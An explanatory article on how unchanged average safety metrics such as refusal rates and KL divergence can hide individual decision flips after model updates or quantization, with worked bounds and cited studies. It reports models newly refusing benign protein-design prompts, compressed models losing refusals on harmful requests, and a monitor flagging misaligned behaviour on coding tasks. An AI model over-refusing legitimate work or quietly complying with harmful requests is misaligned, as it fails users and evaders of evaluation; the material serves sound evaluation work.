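# Decision flips hidden by average safety metrics

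## Decisions, flips and averages

A safety evaluation runs an AI model on a large set of cases and summarizes the results in a few averages. For a chatbot, the cases are often harmful requests, and the average is the share that the model refuses. For a medical predictor, the cases are patient records, and the average may be an error rate. These averages show roughly how safe a model is, but not what it did on any one case. If a developer updates or compresses a model and the average stays the same, the model may still behave differently. For example, a chatbot's refusal rate stays the same if it starts answering some harmful requests it used to refuse and starts refusing an equal number it used to answer.

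An *instance* is one case put to a model, such as a prompt or a patient record. The *decision* is the category, such as refuse or comply, that a *grader* (a person or another model) assigns to the model's output for that instance. The *baseline* is the system as first evaluated, and the *changed version* is the same system after an update, after compression, or under new running conditions. In a *paired comparison*, the evaluator runs both versions on the same instances and compares the results instance by instance. A *flip* is an instance on which the two decisions differ. The *flip rate* is the share of instances that flip, while the *shift* is the net change in an average rate, such as the refusal rate, from the baseline to the changed version.

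Suppose an evaluator puts 1,000 harmful requests to both versions and counts the results like this:

| | Changed version refuses | Changed version complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline refuses** | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| **Baseline complies** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Each version refuses 900 requests, so both refusal rates are 90% and the shift is zero. Yet the decision changed on 100 requests, a flip rate of 10%. Half of those are *harmful flips*, from the right decision to the wrong one: anyone who sends one of these 50 requests now gets help that the baseline withheld. The other 50 are *beneficial flips*, from wrong to right. (The 50 requests in the bottom right cell are unsafe too, but they were unsafe before, so they are not flips.)

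If $n$ instances include $b$ harmful flips and $c$ beneficial flips, the refusal rate shifts by $(c-b)/n$ and the flip rate is $(b+c)/n$. The two refusal rates determine $c-b$ exactly but put only loose limits on $b+c$.

Whether a flip is harmful depends on the right decision for that instance, and refusal is not always right. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts, split equally among benign, borderline and dual-use levels of biological risk. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 75.0% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 90.9%. About nine-tenths of that rise came from the benign prompts, where refusals went from 33.3% to 76.6%, and none came from the dual-use prompts, which both models always refused. A new refusal on a benign prompt is a harmful flip because it blocks legitimate research. When two versions both refuse 100% of a set, as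 they did with the dual-use prompts, the average is enough to show that no decision on that set flipped.

### What the common averages cover

The *refusal rate* is an average over requests, each counted as refused or not. Developers report safety largely as rates like this. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic summed up Claude Opus 5 partly by how often it responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses benign ones. The OpenAI figures leave little doubt that Astra refuses far more of these requests than Sol, but they don't show whether it complies with some that Sol refused.

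*KL divergence* is a finer-grained measure. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) it could write next. KL divergence measures how far one such set of probabilities is from another, in units called nats, and is zero only when the two are identical. Evaluators then average it over tokens. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), for instance, averages it over every token of every answer option, and then over all the questions in a dataset. The paper distinguishes capability metrics, which score each version alone, from distance metrics such as KL divergence, which compare the two versions directly. Because KL divergence is never negative, a change on one token cannot offset a change on another. But the average can still be small when one token changes a lot, if thousands of others change only a little.

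*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a hospital's predictor gives a group of patients a 20% risk of readmission and about 20 in 100 of them come back, the predictor is well calibrated for that group. A calibration error averages the gaps between predicted risk and observed rate over many such groups. It does not determine which patients are in each group, so two equally well calibrated predictors can give the same patient different risks.

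### Cancelling, dilution and measuring the wrong thing

When people say that an average hid a safety problem, they can mean several different things, and the remedies differ.

In the table above, the evaluator measured the right thing, refusal of harmful requests, but the losses and gains cancelled out. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, points out that a two-point gain on a test fits at least three patterns: a small improvement on every question, a large improvement on a few questions, or improvements on some questions that outweigh deterioration on others. Only a paired comparison can distinguish these patterns. In the two model updates that Cacioli examined, with gains of 1.6 and 2.8 points, the third pattern prevailed among the questions where change was detectable.

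Averaging over models can also hide changes that cancel out. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) covers quantization, which means storing a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and computation. Pooled over the models, the refusal rate on 250 safe prompts barely changed, from 18.6% at 16-bit precision to 19.1% at 4-bit, but it rose by 22.4 points in one small Qwen model and fell by 15.2 points in a larger one. Each model's own refusal rate shows these changes without a paired comparison, and someone who plans to deploy one of those models has little use for the pooled figure.

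Dilution, by contrast, can hide changes that all go the same way. Suppose a test set has 10,000 harmful requests, 100 of which concern one especially dangerous subject. If the baseline refuses all 100 and the changed version complies with all 100, while nothing else changes, the refusal rate falls by one percentage point, which a reader could easily mistake for noise. A paired comparison over the whole set does little better, since the flip rate is also 1%. The evaluator has to count those 100 requests separately. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) gave an early warning of this kind. It found that compressing language models did not affect all protected groups equally, and it recommended evaluating each group and dialect individually because aggregate safety metrics can hide shifts between them.

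One way to limit dilution is to restrict the denominator. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, count flips only among the requests that the baseline refused. A prompt that the baseline never refused cannot lose its refusal, so including it could only lower the rate. Averages over tokens are diluted in a similar way. Whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few tokens of its response. If the probabilities change sharply on one of 500 tokens and not at all on the others, the average change over the response is 1/500 of the change on that token.

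The remaining, more basic problem is that the metric may not measure the decision at all. The usual example is perplexity, a standard score for how well a language model predicts a given text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A model can predict ordinary text very well and still comply with a harmful request, so a small rise in perplexity after compression doesn't show that behaviour is intact, although people who compress models often infer that it does.

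Xu and colleagues tested that inference by quantizing the key-value cache, which stores a model's intermediate results for the text so far. With the cache at 4 bits, the perplexity of Mistral-7B rose by only 3%, yet the model complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had refused at full precision. With the cache at 3 bits, the perplexity of LLaMA-3.1 climbed to 31.0 but only 1.7% of its refusals flipped, so an operator judging by perplexity alone would have misidentified which model had lost more of its refusals.

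Dutta and colleagues note that perplexity can also stay the same when lower probabilities on some tokens offset higher probabilities on others. They compare the effect of quantization to adding symmetric random noise to the log-probabilities, though they are unsure how accurate this comparison is. A token-by-token comparison on encyclopedia articles would avoid the cancellation, but it wouldn't measure safety because the articles contain no harmful requests.

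Scores for the quality of generated text fail in the same way. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, the quality score rose or stayed within two points of the baseline while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. In the worst case, a compressed version of Llama 3.2 1B, the score for similarity to reference answers rose by 8.5 points. These were small open models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones, but a steady quality score still wouldn't show that a larger model's refusals were intact. The refusal rate is also an average, and it revealed all nine failures, so a developer would have missed them only by not measuring it.

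### Where "churn" and "negative flip" come from

Concern about hidden flips is older than chatbots. Madani and colleagues were studying disagreement between models in 2004, according to *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021). This disagreement came to be called *churn*. *Launch and Iterate* (2016), by Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, defined churn as the expected percentage of examples on which two classifiers predict different classes, which is the same as the flip rate.

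They worried that companies kept launching new versions of the same classifier, each with changes that helped nobody. Suppose version A is right 90% of the time and version B 91%. At best, B keeps all of A's correct answers and fixes one more case in a hundred, so churn, the share of predictions that change, is 1%. At worst, B breaks 9% of cases and fixes a different 10%, so churn is 19%. Accuracy rises by one point in both scenarios. High churn disorients users and can disrupt other software that depends on the classifier. It also makes the accuracy gain harder to establish. They calculated that labelling 10 changed cases is enough in the first scenario, while the second takes almost 1,000. Measuring churn requires no labels, since an evaluator can see that two predictions differ without knowing which is right.

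Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, focused on the people who rely on the predictions. They imagine a doctor who uses a system that is 95% accurate at predicting readmissions and has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions because she still trusts the system on those patients.

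Bansal and colleagues tested the idea in an online game in which workers sorted objects with the help of an AI adviser. A worker could accept the adviser's recommendation, at the risk of a penalty four times the reward, or forgo the reward and compute the right answer. Halfway through, the adviser's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. When the update introduced errors on kinds of objects the adviser had previously got right, teams did worse than with no update at all, because workers had to relearn when to trust it. An update that introduced no new errors improved results. Bansal and colleagues also proposed a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the table of refusals above, the score would be 850 out of 900, or 94%.

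The term *negative flip* comes from image recognition. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used it for an image that the old model classified correctly and the new one does not, which corresponds to a harmful flip. They called the reverse, which corresponds to a beneficial flip, a positive flip. They were motivated by the case of photo software that, after an update, makes mistakes on old photos the previous version got right. They found that flips occur even between equally accurate models. Two networks that differed only in their random starting values were both 78.3% accurate but disagreed on 10.4% of the test images.

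*Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) weighs negative flips more heavily than positive ones, because a better average does little for a user whose own results got worse. If a negative flip counts ten times as much as a positive one, the paper's rule replaces a stored prediction only when the new label is more than ten times as probable as the old one.

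*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) extended the idea to language tasks, measuring negative flips in text classifiers and finding them even after very slight changes to training. In 2024, Dutta and colleagues extended the study of flips to compressed large language models. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) study flips between successive releases of open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code.

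Definitions of flips have changed over time, which affects comparisons between published figures. Dutta and colleagues leave out cases where one wrong answer replaces another; on multiple-choice tests, including them would raise the count by 20–40%. To calculate the negative flip rate, Yan and colleagues divide negative flips by all instances, while Sheng and Lu divide by the instances that the old model got right. If a baseline refuses 100 of 1,000 harmful requests and the changed version complies with 50 of those 100, the negative flip rate is 5% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

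## How many flips an unchanged refusal rate can hide

If two versions of a model answer the same prompts, their refusal rates set a minimum and a maximum for the flip rate. Call the baseline's refusal rate $r_1$ and the changed version's $r_2$, and let $s$ be the share of prompts that both versions refuse. Suppose all the prompts are harmful, so that refusal is always the right decision. The harmful flips are the prompts that the baseline refuses and the changed version doesn't, which make up a share $r_1 - s$ of the total. By the same logic, the beneficial flips make up a share $r_2 - s$. Adding the two gives

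$$\text{flip rate} = r_1 + r_2 - 2s.$$

Someone who knows both averages therefore lacks only $s$. It can't exceed the smaller of the two refusal rates, because a prompt that both versions refuse counts towards each. It can't be too small either: if the two rates add up to more than 100%, the two sets of refusals must overlap by at least the excess. Substituting the largest and smallest possible values of $s$ gives the limits:

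$$|r_1 - r_2| \;\le\; \text{flip rate} \;\le\; \min(r_1 + r_2,\; 2 - r_1 - r_2).$$

The share of harmful flips lies between $\max(r_1 - r_2,\, 0)$ and $\min(r_1,\, 1 - r_2)$.

The table below applies the first formula to versions with equal refusal rates. The middle column shows what the flip rate would be if knowing one version's decision on a prompt didn't help predict the other's.

| Refusal rate of both versions | Minimum flip rate | Flip rate if decisions are unrelated | Maximum flip rate |
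|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 0% | 18% | 20% |
| 99% | 0% | 1.98% | 2% |

An unchanged average can hide the most in the middle of the range. At 50%, the two versions could disagree about every single prompt. At 99%, each version complies with only 1% of prompts, so at most 2% can flip. (The same holds at 1%, with the roles of refusing and complying swapped.)

Even the low maximum at 99% allows flips that can matter. On 100,000 harmful prompts, each version complies with 1,000, and the averages don't show whether these are the same 1,000. If the developer had built a filter based on the baseline's failures, it might miss every new failure.

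The limits also apply when the average moves. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of prompts in cyber jailbreak tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If both models faced the same prompts, between 32.5% and 49.5% of the decisions flipped, and harmful flips could account for anywhere from none to 8.5% of the prompts.

### Why more data doesn't settle it

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studied the same problem in A/B tests, in which a company randomly shows each user one of two versions of a product. If half the users shown each version click, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half of all users to start clicking and the other half to stop.

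Kallus's main quantity is the *fraction negatively affected*, the share of people who would have a good outcome under the old version and a bad one under the new. If refusing a harmful prompt counts as the good outcome, this is the share of harmful flips. In a simple example, a quarter of people do well under both versions, a quarter under neither, a quarter under only the old one, and a quarter under only the new one. Half do well under each version, so the average effect of the change is zero, but it harms the quarter who do well only under the old version.

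Recruiting more users wouldn't reveal that quarter. When a user sees the new version and doesn't click, the company's record is the same whether or not they would have clicked on the old one. Even with unlimited users, the company would learn the exact click rate under each version but not how many users would click on the old version and not the new one. Statisticians call such a quantity *unidentifiable*. Kallus proved that the fraction harmed by switching everyone is identifiable only in degenerate cases, where in almost every group of users that the data can distinguish, at least one version gives everyone the same outcome.

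What the data can provide is a range. If $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the rates of good outcomes under the old and new versions, then

$$\max(\mu_0 - \mu_1,\, 0) \;\le\; \text{fraction negatively affected} \;\le\; \min(\mu_0,\, 1 - \mu_1).$$

These are the same limits on harmful flips, written in different notation. They are known as the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, and *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) traces them to work by Hoeffding in 1940 and Fréchet in 1951. The bounds are *sharp*, meaning that for every value in the range, some possible population has that value and would produce exactly the observed averages. Narrowing the range therefore requires more information or an extra assumption.

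As *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) explains, random assignment makes each average trustworthy but gives no information about the joint distribution of the two outcomes. The same paper notes that the true value reaches the ends of the range only in extreme cases, so the maximum is a poor guess at the actual number of flips. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026), which divides harm by the causal path that produces it, faces the same obstacle and can also give only bounds.

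### Narrowing the range with categories

Refusal rates by category can narrow the range a great deal. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of prompts about weapons and about fraud, and the two versions refuse them at these rates:

| Category | Baseline refuses | Changed version refuses | Harmful flips within the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Fraud | 80% | 100% | 0% |
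| All prompts | 90% | 90% | 10% |

The bottom row's two refusal rates are consistent with harmful flips on anywhere from 0% to 10% of prompts. With the category rates, we can tell that the figure is exactly 10%. The baseline refused every weapons prompt, so the 20% of weapons prompts that the changed version answers are all harmful flips, and they make up 10% of all prompts. Fraud has no harmful flips because the changed version refuses every fraud prompt. The beneficial flips on fraud are another 10% of all prompts, so the total flip rate is exactly 20%, the most that an unchanged 90% average allows.

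The answer is exact because in each category one of the versions refuses everything, which is Kallus's degenerate case. Less extreme rates leave some uncertainty. If the weapons rate fell from 95% to 85% and the fraud rate rose from 85% to 95%, harmful flips would make up 10–15% of weapons prompts and 0–5% of fraud prompts, or 5–10% of the whole set. If both categories stayed at 90%, the breakdown would add nothing. Categories raise the minimum flip rate only if refusals rose in some and fell in others. They lower the maximum only if the versions mostly refuse in some and mostly answer in others.

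Kallus generalizes this procedure by computing the bounds for each group of people with the same recorded characteristics and then averaging them. In a simulation, the range for the fraction harmed shrank from 0–50% to exactly 25% as the characteristics became better predictors of the outcome.

Kallus reanalysed real data from an experiment on French job seekers, some of whom received public counselling and some private. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would have slightly increased the share who found work within six months. Without data on personal characteristics, the lower bound on the fraction harmed by the move was zero. With those data it was above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so some people must have been worse off under the public programme. But the characteristics were only weakly informative, and the range of possible values for the fraction harmed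 stayed wide. The method also could not identify the individuals harmed.

The bounds can be far from the actual count. In the protein-design test by Weidener and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both refused 75.0% of the time on the same 141 prompts. Based on that average alone, the flip rate could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. Using the refusal rates for each of the three risk levels narrows the range to about 0.3–28%. The maximum falls so far because both models refused benign prompts only about a third of the time but refused the others nearly always. When the researchers compared the models trial by trial, they found three changes in each direction among 703 matched trials, a flip rate of 0.9%.

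The next update, from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, also had a flip rate close to the minimum. The overall refusal rates imply a flip rate of 15.9–34.1%, and the paired trials showed 16.1%, with 112 trials changing to refusal and one changing the other way. Two comparisons from one developer don't establish a rule. Weidener and colleagues think Anthropic's refusals may partly reflect filtering around the model, since 99.8% of the refusals cited safety policy as the reason. Two versions behind the same filter would tend to refuse the same prompts, which may explain some of the agreement.

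Category totals can also hide flips. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of refusals on dangerous biology questions, charts the net change from May to July in the number of questions a model refused in each theme. A blank cell means that no question flipped, while "+0" means that at least one flipped each way and the changes cancelled out. The chart doesn't show how many flipped, so it could be one or ten in each direction.

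### Counting flips instead of bounding them

An evaluator can run the same stored prompt through both the baseline and the changed version, and so fill in all four cells of the table. An A/B test can't show the same person both versions under identical conditions, because the first exposure can't be undone. Because developers of AI models can usually count the flips directly, the bounds are mainly useful to outsiders who have only the published averages.

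OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying recent ChatGPT conversations by removing the older model's reply and having a candidate model write a new one. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way, after removing identifying information, to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. Because each conversation has an old and a new reply to the same text, a grader could also label both and count the flips. OpenAI reports only aggregate findings from this private data, but a two-by-two table of decisions is also an aggregate, and publishing one wouldn't expose any conversation.

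OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That ratio doesn't show how many tasks flipped. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor flagged Sol on 2% of the tasks and Astra on 1%. If Sol was also flagged on every task where Astra was, the update only removed problems, and 1% of tasks flipped. If Sol was flagged on none of those tasks, 3% flipped.

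Replay lets an evaluator observe both replies, but not everything that follows from them. OpenAI simulates a single reply, whereas a real user would read it and respond, perhaps by rephrasing a request that the model had refused. Users may also adapt to a new model and ask it for different things. An evaluator who wants to measure what people do next faces the same problem as Kallus, because each person's behavior can be observed with only one of the two models.

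### When outputs are random

So far, we have assumed that each version always makes the same decision on a given prompt. In practice, chatbots usually choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a version may refuse a prompt on some attempts and comply on others. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that even two identical copies of a model can therefore disagree.

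Suppose the baseline refuses a harmful prompt 90% of the time and the changed version 80% of the time. If the evaluator independently samples one reply from each, the chance of a harmful flip is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, and the chance of a beneficial flip is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. The two replies disagree 26% of the time, although the refusal probability differs by only 10 points.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues propose giving both versions the same random numbers, in practice by using the same random seed. They analysed the case in which a model has only two possible replies, each one token long. The sampler must satisfy counterfactual stability, which roughly means that if it picks a token, it would still pick that token with the same random numbers had the token's probability been higher. The standard sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, meets this condition. Under these assumptions,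 the two versions in the example disagree exactly 10% of the time, and every disagreement is a harmful flip. Each version's refusal rate stays the same because sharing the random numbers changes only which outputs are paired.

The flip rates of 26% and 10% are equally correct for this prompt, because the refusal probabilities don't determine how to pair one random output with another. The evaluator has to choose the pairing. The bounds from the start of this section apply here too, with probabilities in place of rates, so any pairing must give a flip rate between 10% and 30%. Shared random numbers give the minimum, which makes them useful for removing disagreement due only to luck. In the experiments, they also reduced the number of samples needed to compare the average scores of similar models by up to 75%. The proof doesn't extend to long replies, but the effect appeared there as well.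 When another model judged open-ended answers from a Llama model and its 8-bit version, ties were 24% more common with shared random numbers than with independent ones.

An evaluator can sample each prompt many times to estimate how often each version refuses it, which is like making every prompt its own category. The average over prompts of $|p_1 - p_2|$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two versions' refusal probabilities on a prompt, is the lowest flip rate that any pairing could produce. With only a few samples per prompt, chance would inflate this figure. If the evaluator turns randomness off, so that the model always picks its most probable token, every probability becomes 0 or 1 and the flip count is exact, but it describes a setting that users may never encounter.

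Weidener and colleagues sampled five replies per prompt with randomness on, so the six disagreements they found between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 depend partly on how they paired the trials. When they compared the majority decision on each prompt, no prompt flipped. A majority vote avoids arbitrary pairing, but it can hide changes in how often a model refuses. If the old version refuses a dangerous prompt five times out of five and the new version refuses it three times out of five, the majority decision is the same, even though the new version answers two of the five attempts.

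## What KL divergence says about changed decisions

Developers who compress a language model often report how much it differs from the original as a KL divergence. This is easy to compute because it only requires running both versions on the same text, with no labeling of outputs. But someone deciding whether to deploy the compressed model would rather know how many decisions changed. An evaluator can now estimate that number fairly well for next-token choices in ordinary text from a related measure, total variation, but the estimate does not extend to refusals.

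### Three averages over the same text

Suppose the baseline and the changed version read the same text of $T$ tokens. At each position $t$, the baseline gives probability $p_t(v)$ to each token $v$ that could come next, and the changed version gives it $q_t(v)$. The average KL divergence, the average total variation (TV) and the flip rate are

$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_v p_t(v)\,\bigl[\ln p_t(v) - \ln q_t(v)\bigr],$$

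$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_v \left|p_t(v) - q_t(v)\right|,$$

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max p_t \neq \arg\max q_t\right].$$

Each position in the text counts as an instance here, and the decision is the token with the highest probability. The last formula adds 1 for every position where the two versions rank different tokens first.

Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, describe total variation as the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is also the lowest rate of disagreement that any pairing of random outputs can produce. With only two options, it equals the $|p_1 - p_2|$ from the previous section. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, grade compressed models by one minus the total variation,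 because "99% agreement" is easier to interpret than a value in nats.

A few cases with only two possible tokens show that KL does not count decisions:

| Baseline probabilities | Changed version | KL (nats) | TV | Does the top token change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% / 49% | 49% / 51% | 0.0008 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 99% / 1% | 60% / 40% | 0.46 | 0.39 | No |
| 99.9% / 0.1% | 0.1% / 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.998 | Yes |

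The near-tie and the decisive reversal each flip one decision, but the KL divergence of the reversal is more than 8,000 times that of the near-tie. The move from 99% to 60% flips nothing, yet its KL is over 500 times that of the near-tie. If every position in a text were a near-tie like the one in the top row, the flip rate could be 100% at an average KL of 0.0008 nats. Total variation at a single token doesn't show whether the decision flipped either, since it is 0.02 for the near-tie and 0.39 for the move from 99% to 60%.

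Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to at most $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$. Helcig and colleagues note that this limit is loose. They compressed a Llama model to a KL of 0.004 nats, which allows a total variation of up to 4.5%, but the measured value was 0.6%.

KL also depends on which version comes first. The formula above weights each token by its probability under the baseline, which is the *forward* direction. Weighting by the changed version gives the *reverse* direction. For the move from 99% to 60%, forward KL is 0.46 nats and reverse KL is 1.18. *TempQuant* (2026), which corrects compressed models by adjusting how sharply their probabilities peak, finds that the two directions disagree mainly on tokens where the top choice flipped. Sharpening the compressed model's probabilities there lowers reverse KL, because it takes probability away from tokens to which the original gave almost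 none. It also takes more probability from the original's top choice, which raises forward KL. The best temperature (lower is sharper) was 1.09–1.22 under forward KL and 0.15–0.20 under reverse KL, though the reverse KL search also discarded unlikely tokens. A KL reported without its direction is therefore hard to interpret for tokens that flipped.

Rounding errors can make very small KL values unreliable. The true KL is never negative, but rounding can push the computed value for a token below zero. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tested a standard routine on two 8-bit models that were almost identical to their originals. The routine returned negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of tokens, and it understated the average KL by 19.0% and 4.4%. If two compressed models both have tiny KLs, the difference between them may come from rounding errors.

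### How a small average can hide a decisive change

A seemingly negligible average KL of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 3 nats over a 300-token reply. The decisive reversal in the table contributes 6.9 nats. If the two versions assigned identical probabilities at every other token, an average of 0.01 would allow one such reversal in 3/6.9, or about 43%, of replies. If each reversal fell on the token where a reply starts to refuse or to comply, the changed version could lose 43% of its refusals. A slightly less complete reversal, in which a token's probability falls from 99.9% to 5%, contributes just under 3 nats, so every reply could contain one.

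This example is a constructed worst case, not a forecast, because it puts all the divergence on the most damaging token. Ordinary compression changes many tokens slightly, and those small changes account for part of the 3 nats. The example shows only that a large loss of refusals is possible at 0.01 nats.

Switching to another average over tokens wouldn't help. If 43% of 300-token replies each contain one reversal, the flip rate per token is about 0.15%, and so is the total variation. The changed version would easily meet Helcig and colleagues' standard of at least 99% agreement for a compressed model to be practically indistinguishable from its original.

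Averaging over fewer tokens does help. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) point out that including the prompt dilutes the result with tokens the model didn't have to write, so they score only the reply for some of their measurements. *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant* (2026) raises a similar objection to using KL to measure how compression shifts attention (the mechanism inside the model that weighs earlier tokens). Typical cases dominate that average too, and can mask a rare but severe change in which token receives the most weight.

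### Why flips follow the square root of KL

The examples so far show what KL allows. Felicio (2026) measured what compression does in practice in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, using 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The nine kinds of alteration included several methods of quantization, pruning (setting some of a model's weights to zero), removing whole layers, and adding random noise to the weights. The texts included school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and encyclopedia articles. Each original model and its altered copy always read the same fixed text, so an early disagreement could not make their later inputs differ. The study covered 54 combinations of model and text.

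Within each combination, the flip rate grew roughly as the square root of KL. Suppose an alteration shifts the model's raw scores for each token by a small amount $\epsilon$. The gap between the top two tokens then changes in proportion to $\epsilon$, and so does the number of positions where they swap ranks. KL is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, and a smooth curve is flat near its minimum, so KL grows as $\epsilon^2$. Flips therefore grow as $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$.

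The measured exponents averaged between 0.48 and 0.53 depending on the text, close to the predicted 0.5, although many differed from it by more than chance would explain. The relation held well for KL divergences up to about 0.25 nats. Above that, flips exceeded the square-root prediction by a growing margin, and when Felicio stored the weights at 2 bits, nearly every top token changed.

The flip rate therefore falls by a smaller proportion than KL does. To halve the flip rate, a developer has to cut KL to about a quarter. Felicio checked this on Gemma models that Google had trained with later quantization in mind. Their KL was 29–57% of what ordinary quantization produced, but their flip rate was 55–77% of the rate under ordinary quantization.

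### Why the same KL means different things on different texts

The square-root relation depends on a conversion factor, the flip rate per unit of $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, which ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across the 54 combinations. An average KL of 0.01 nats could therefore mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of top tokens changed. Changing only the text shifted the factor 1.6- to 2.6-fold.

Most of this variation comes from taking the average before the square root. Felicio isolates the effect in a *Jensen factor*,

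$$J = \frac{\text{average of } \sqrt{\text{KL}_t}}{\sqrt{\text{average of } \text{KL}_t}},$$

where $\text{KL}_t$ is the divergence at one token. Take two texts of 100 tokens, each with an average KL of 0.01 nats. If every token in one text has a KL of 0.01, then $J$ is 1. If a single token in the other text has a KL of 1 nat and the rest have none, $J$ is 0.1. The single token can flip only once, while the evenly spread divergence can flip many near-ties.

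In the experiments, the Jensen factor $J$ was typically 0.38 on the mathematics problems, where most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. It was typically 0.75 on encyclopedia text, where uncertainty is more even. $J$ accounted for 70% of the variation in the conversion factor, so a given KL divergence corresponded to fewer flips on the mathematics problems than on encyclopedia text.

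This isn't entirely reassuring for safety. The 43% example has a very low $J$, and its flip rate is far below the 1.3–5.7% typical at 0.01 nats, but each of its few flips overturns a near-certain choice.

### Total variation as an estimate of the flip rate

Total variation avoids the problem because it grows in proportion to $\epsilon$ at every token, as flips do. Across all 802 altered models, the ratio of flip rate to total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the ratios were between 0.89 and 1.29. If the reported total variation on ordinary text is 2%, readers can assume that roughly 2% of top tokens changed.

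A simplified case shows why the ratio is near one. Suppose there are only two possible tokens at each position, and the probability of the more likely one is equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Compression moves that probability up or down by one percentage point at random, so total variation is 1% at every position. The top token changes only if its probability was below 51%, which is true of 2% of positions, and compression moved it down, which happens half the time. So 1% of positions flip.

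Real text departs from this picture in two ways. The top two tokens are nearly tied more often than an even spread implies, which adds flips, and tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which adds total variation without adding flips. These effects roughly offset each other. Felicio found that random noise in the token scores reproduced the ratio with a typical error of about 3%, so the ratio seems to stay near one because compression disturbs the scores much as random noise does. The ratio is not guaranteed to stay near one for a change that targets particular decisions, and Felicio warns that anyone using it on fine-tuned models (models with further training) has to check first that it holds.

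The *margin* at a position is the leading token's probability minus the runner-up's. Felicio proves that for any change that replaces the top token, total variation at that position is at least half the baseline's margin. For another token to overtake the leader, the leader's loss plus the other token's gain must at least equal the gap between the two tokens, and neither the loss nor the gain can exceed the total variation. A near-tie of 51% to 49% can flip at a total variation of 1%, while a lead of 99.9% to 0.1% needs at least 49.9%.

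Over a whole text, this gives

$$\text{flip rate} \;\le\; F(h) + \frac{2\,\text{TV}}{h},$$

where $h$ is any margin the evaluator chooses and $F(h)$ is the share of positions whose margin is smaller than $h$. For example, if the average total variation is 1% and 5% of positions have margins below 40 points, at most 5% + 5% = 10% of top tokens can have changed. The limit is usually far too cautious: typical flip rates in the study were 16% of what it allows. It also applies only to the text that the evaluator measured.

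### Ranking compressed models

A reader who compares two compressed models may only want to know which one changed fewer decisions. Felicio took all pairs of altered models whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the one with more flips had the smaller divergence:

| What the two models share | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same original model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
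| Same original model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Neither | 10.8% | 1.3% |

Within one model and one text, KL ranks altered copies very well by how many token choices changed. Dutta and colleagues had already found that KL and flips rise together. Using a conversion factor fitted to the same model and text, Felicio predicted the flip rate of another altered copy from $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ with a median error of 2.4%, compared with 1.6% for total variation. A developer choosing between two ways to compress a model can therefore rely on KL to tell which one changes fewer token choices, provided both were tested on the same text. KL also detects shifts in probability that have not yet flipped a choice. When both versions can be run, though, Felicio recommends counting the flips directly, which takes no more computation.

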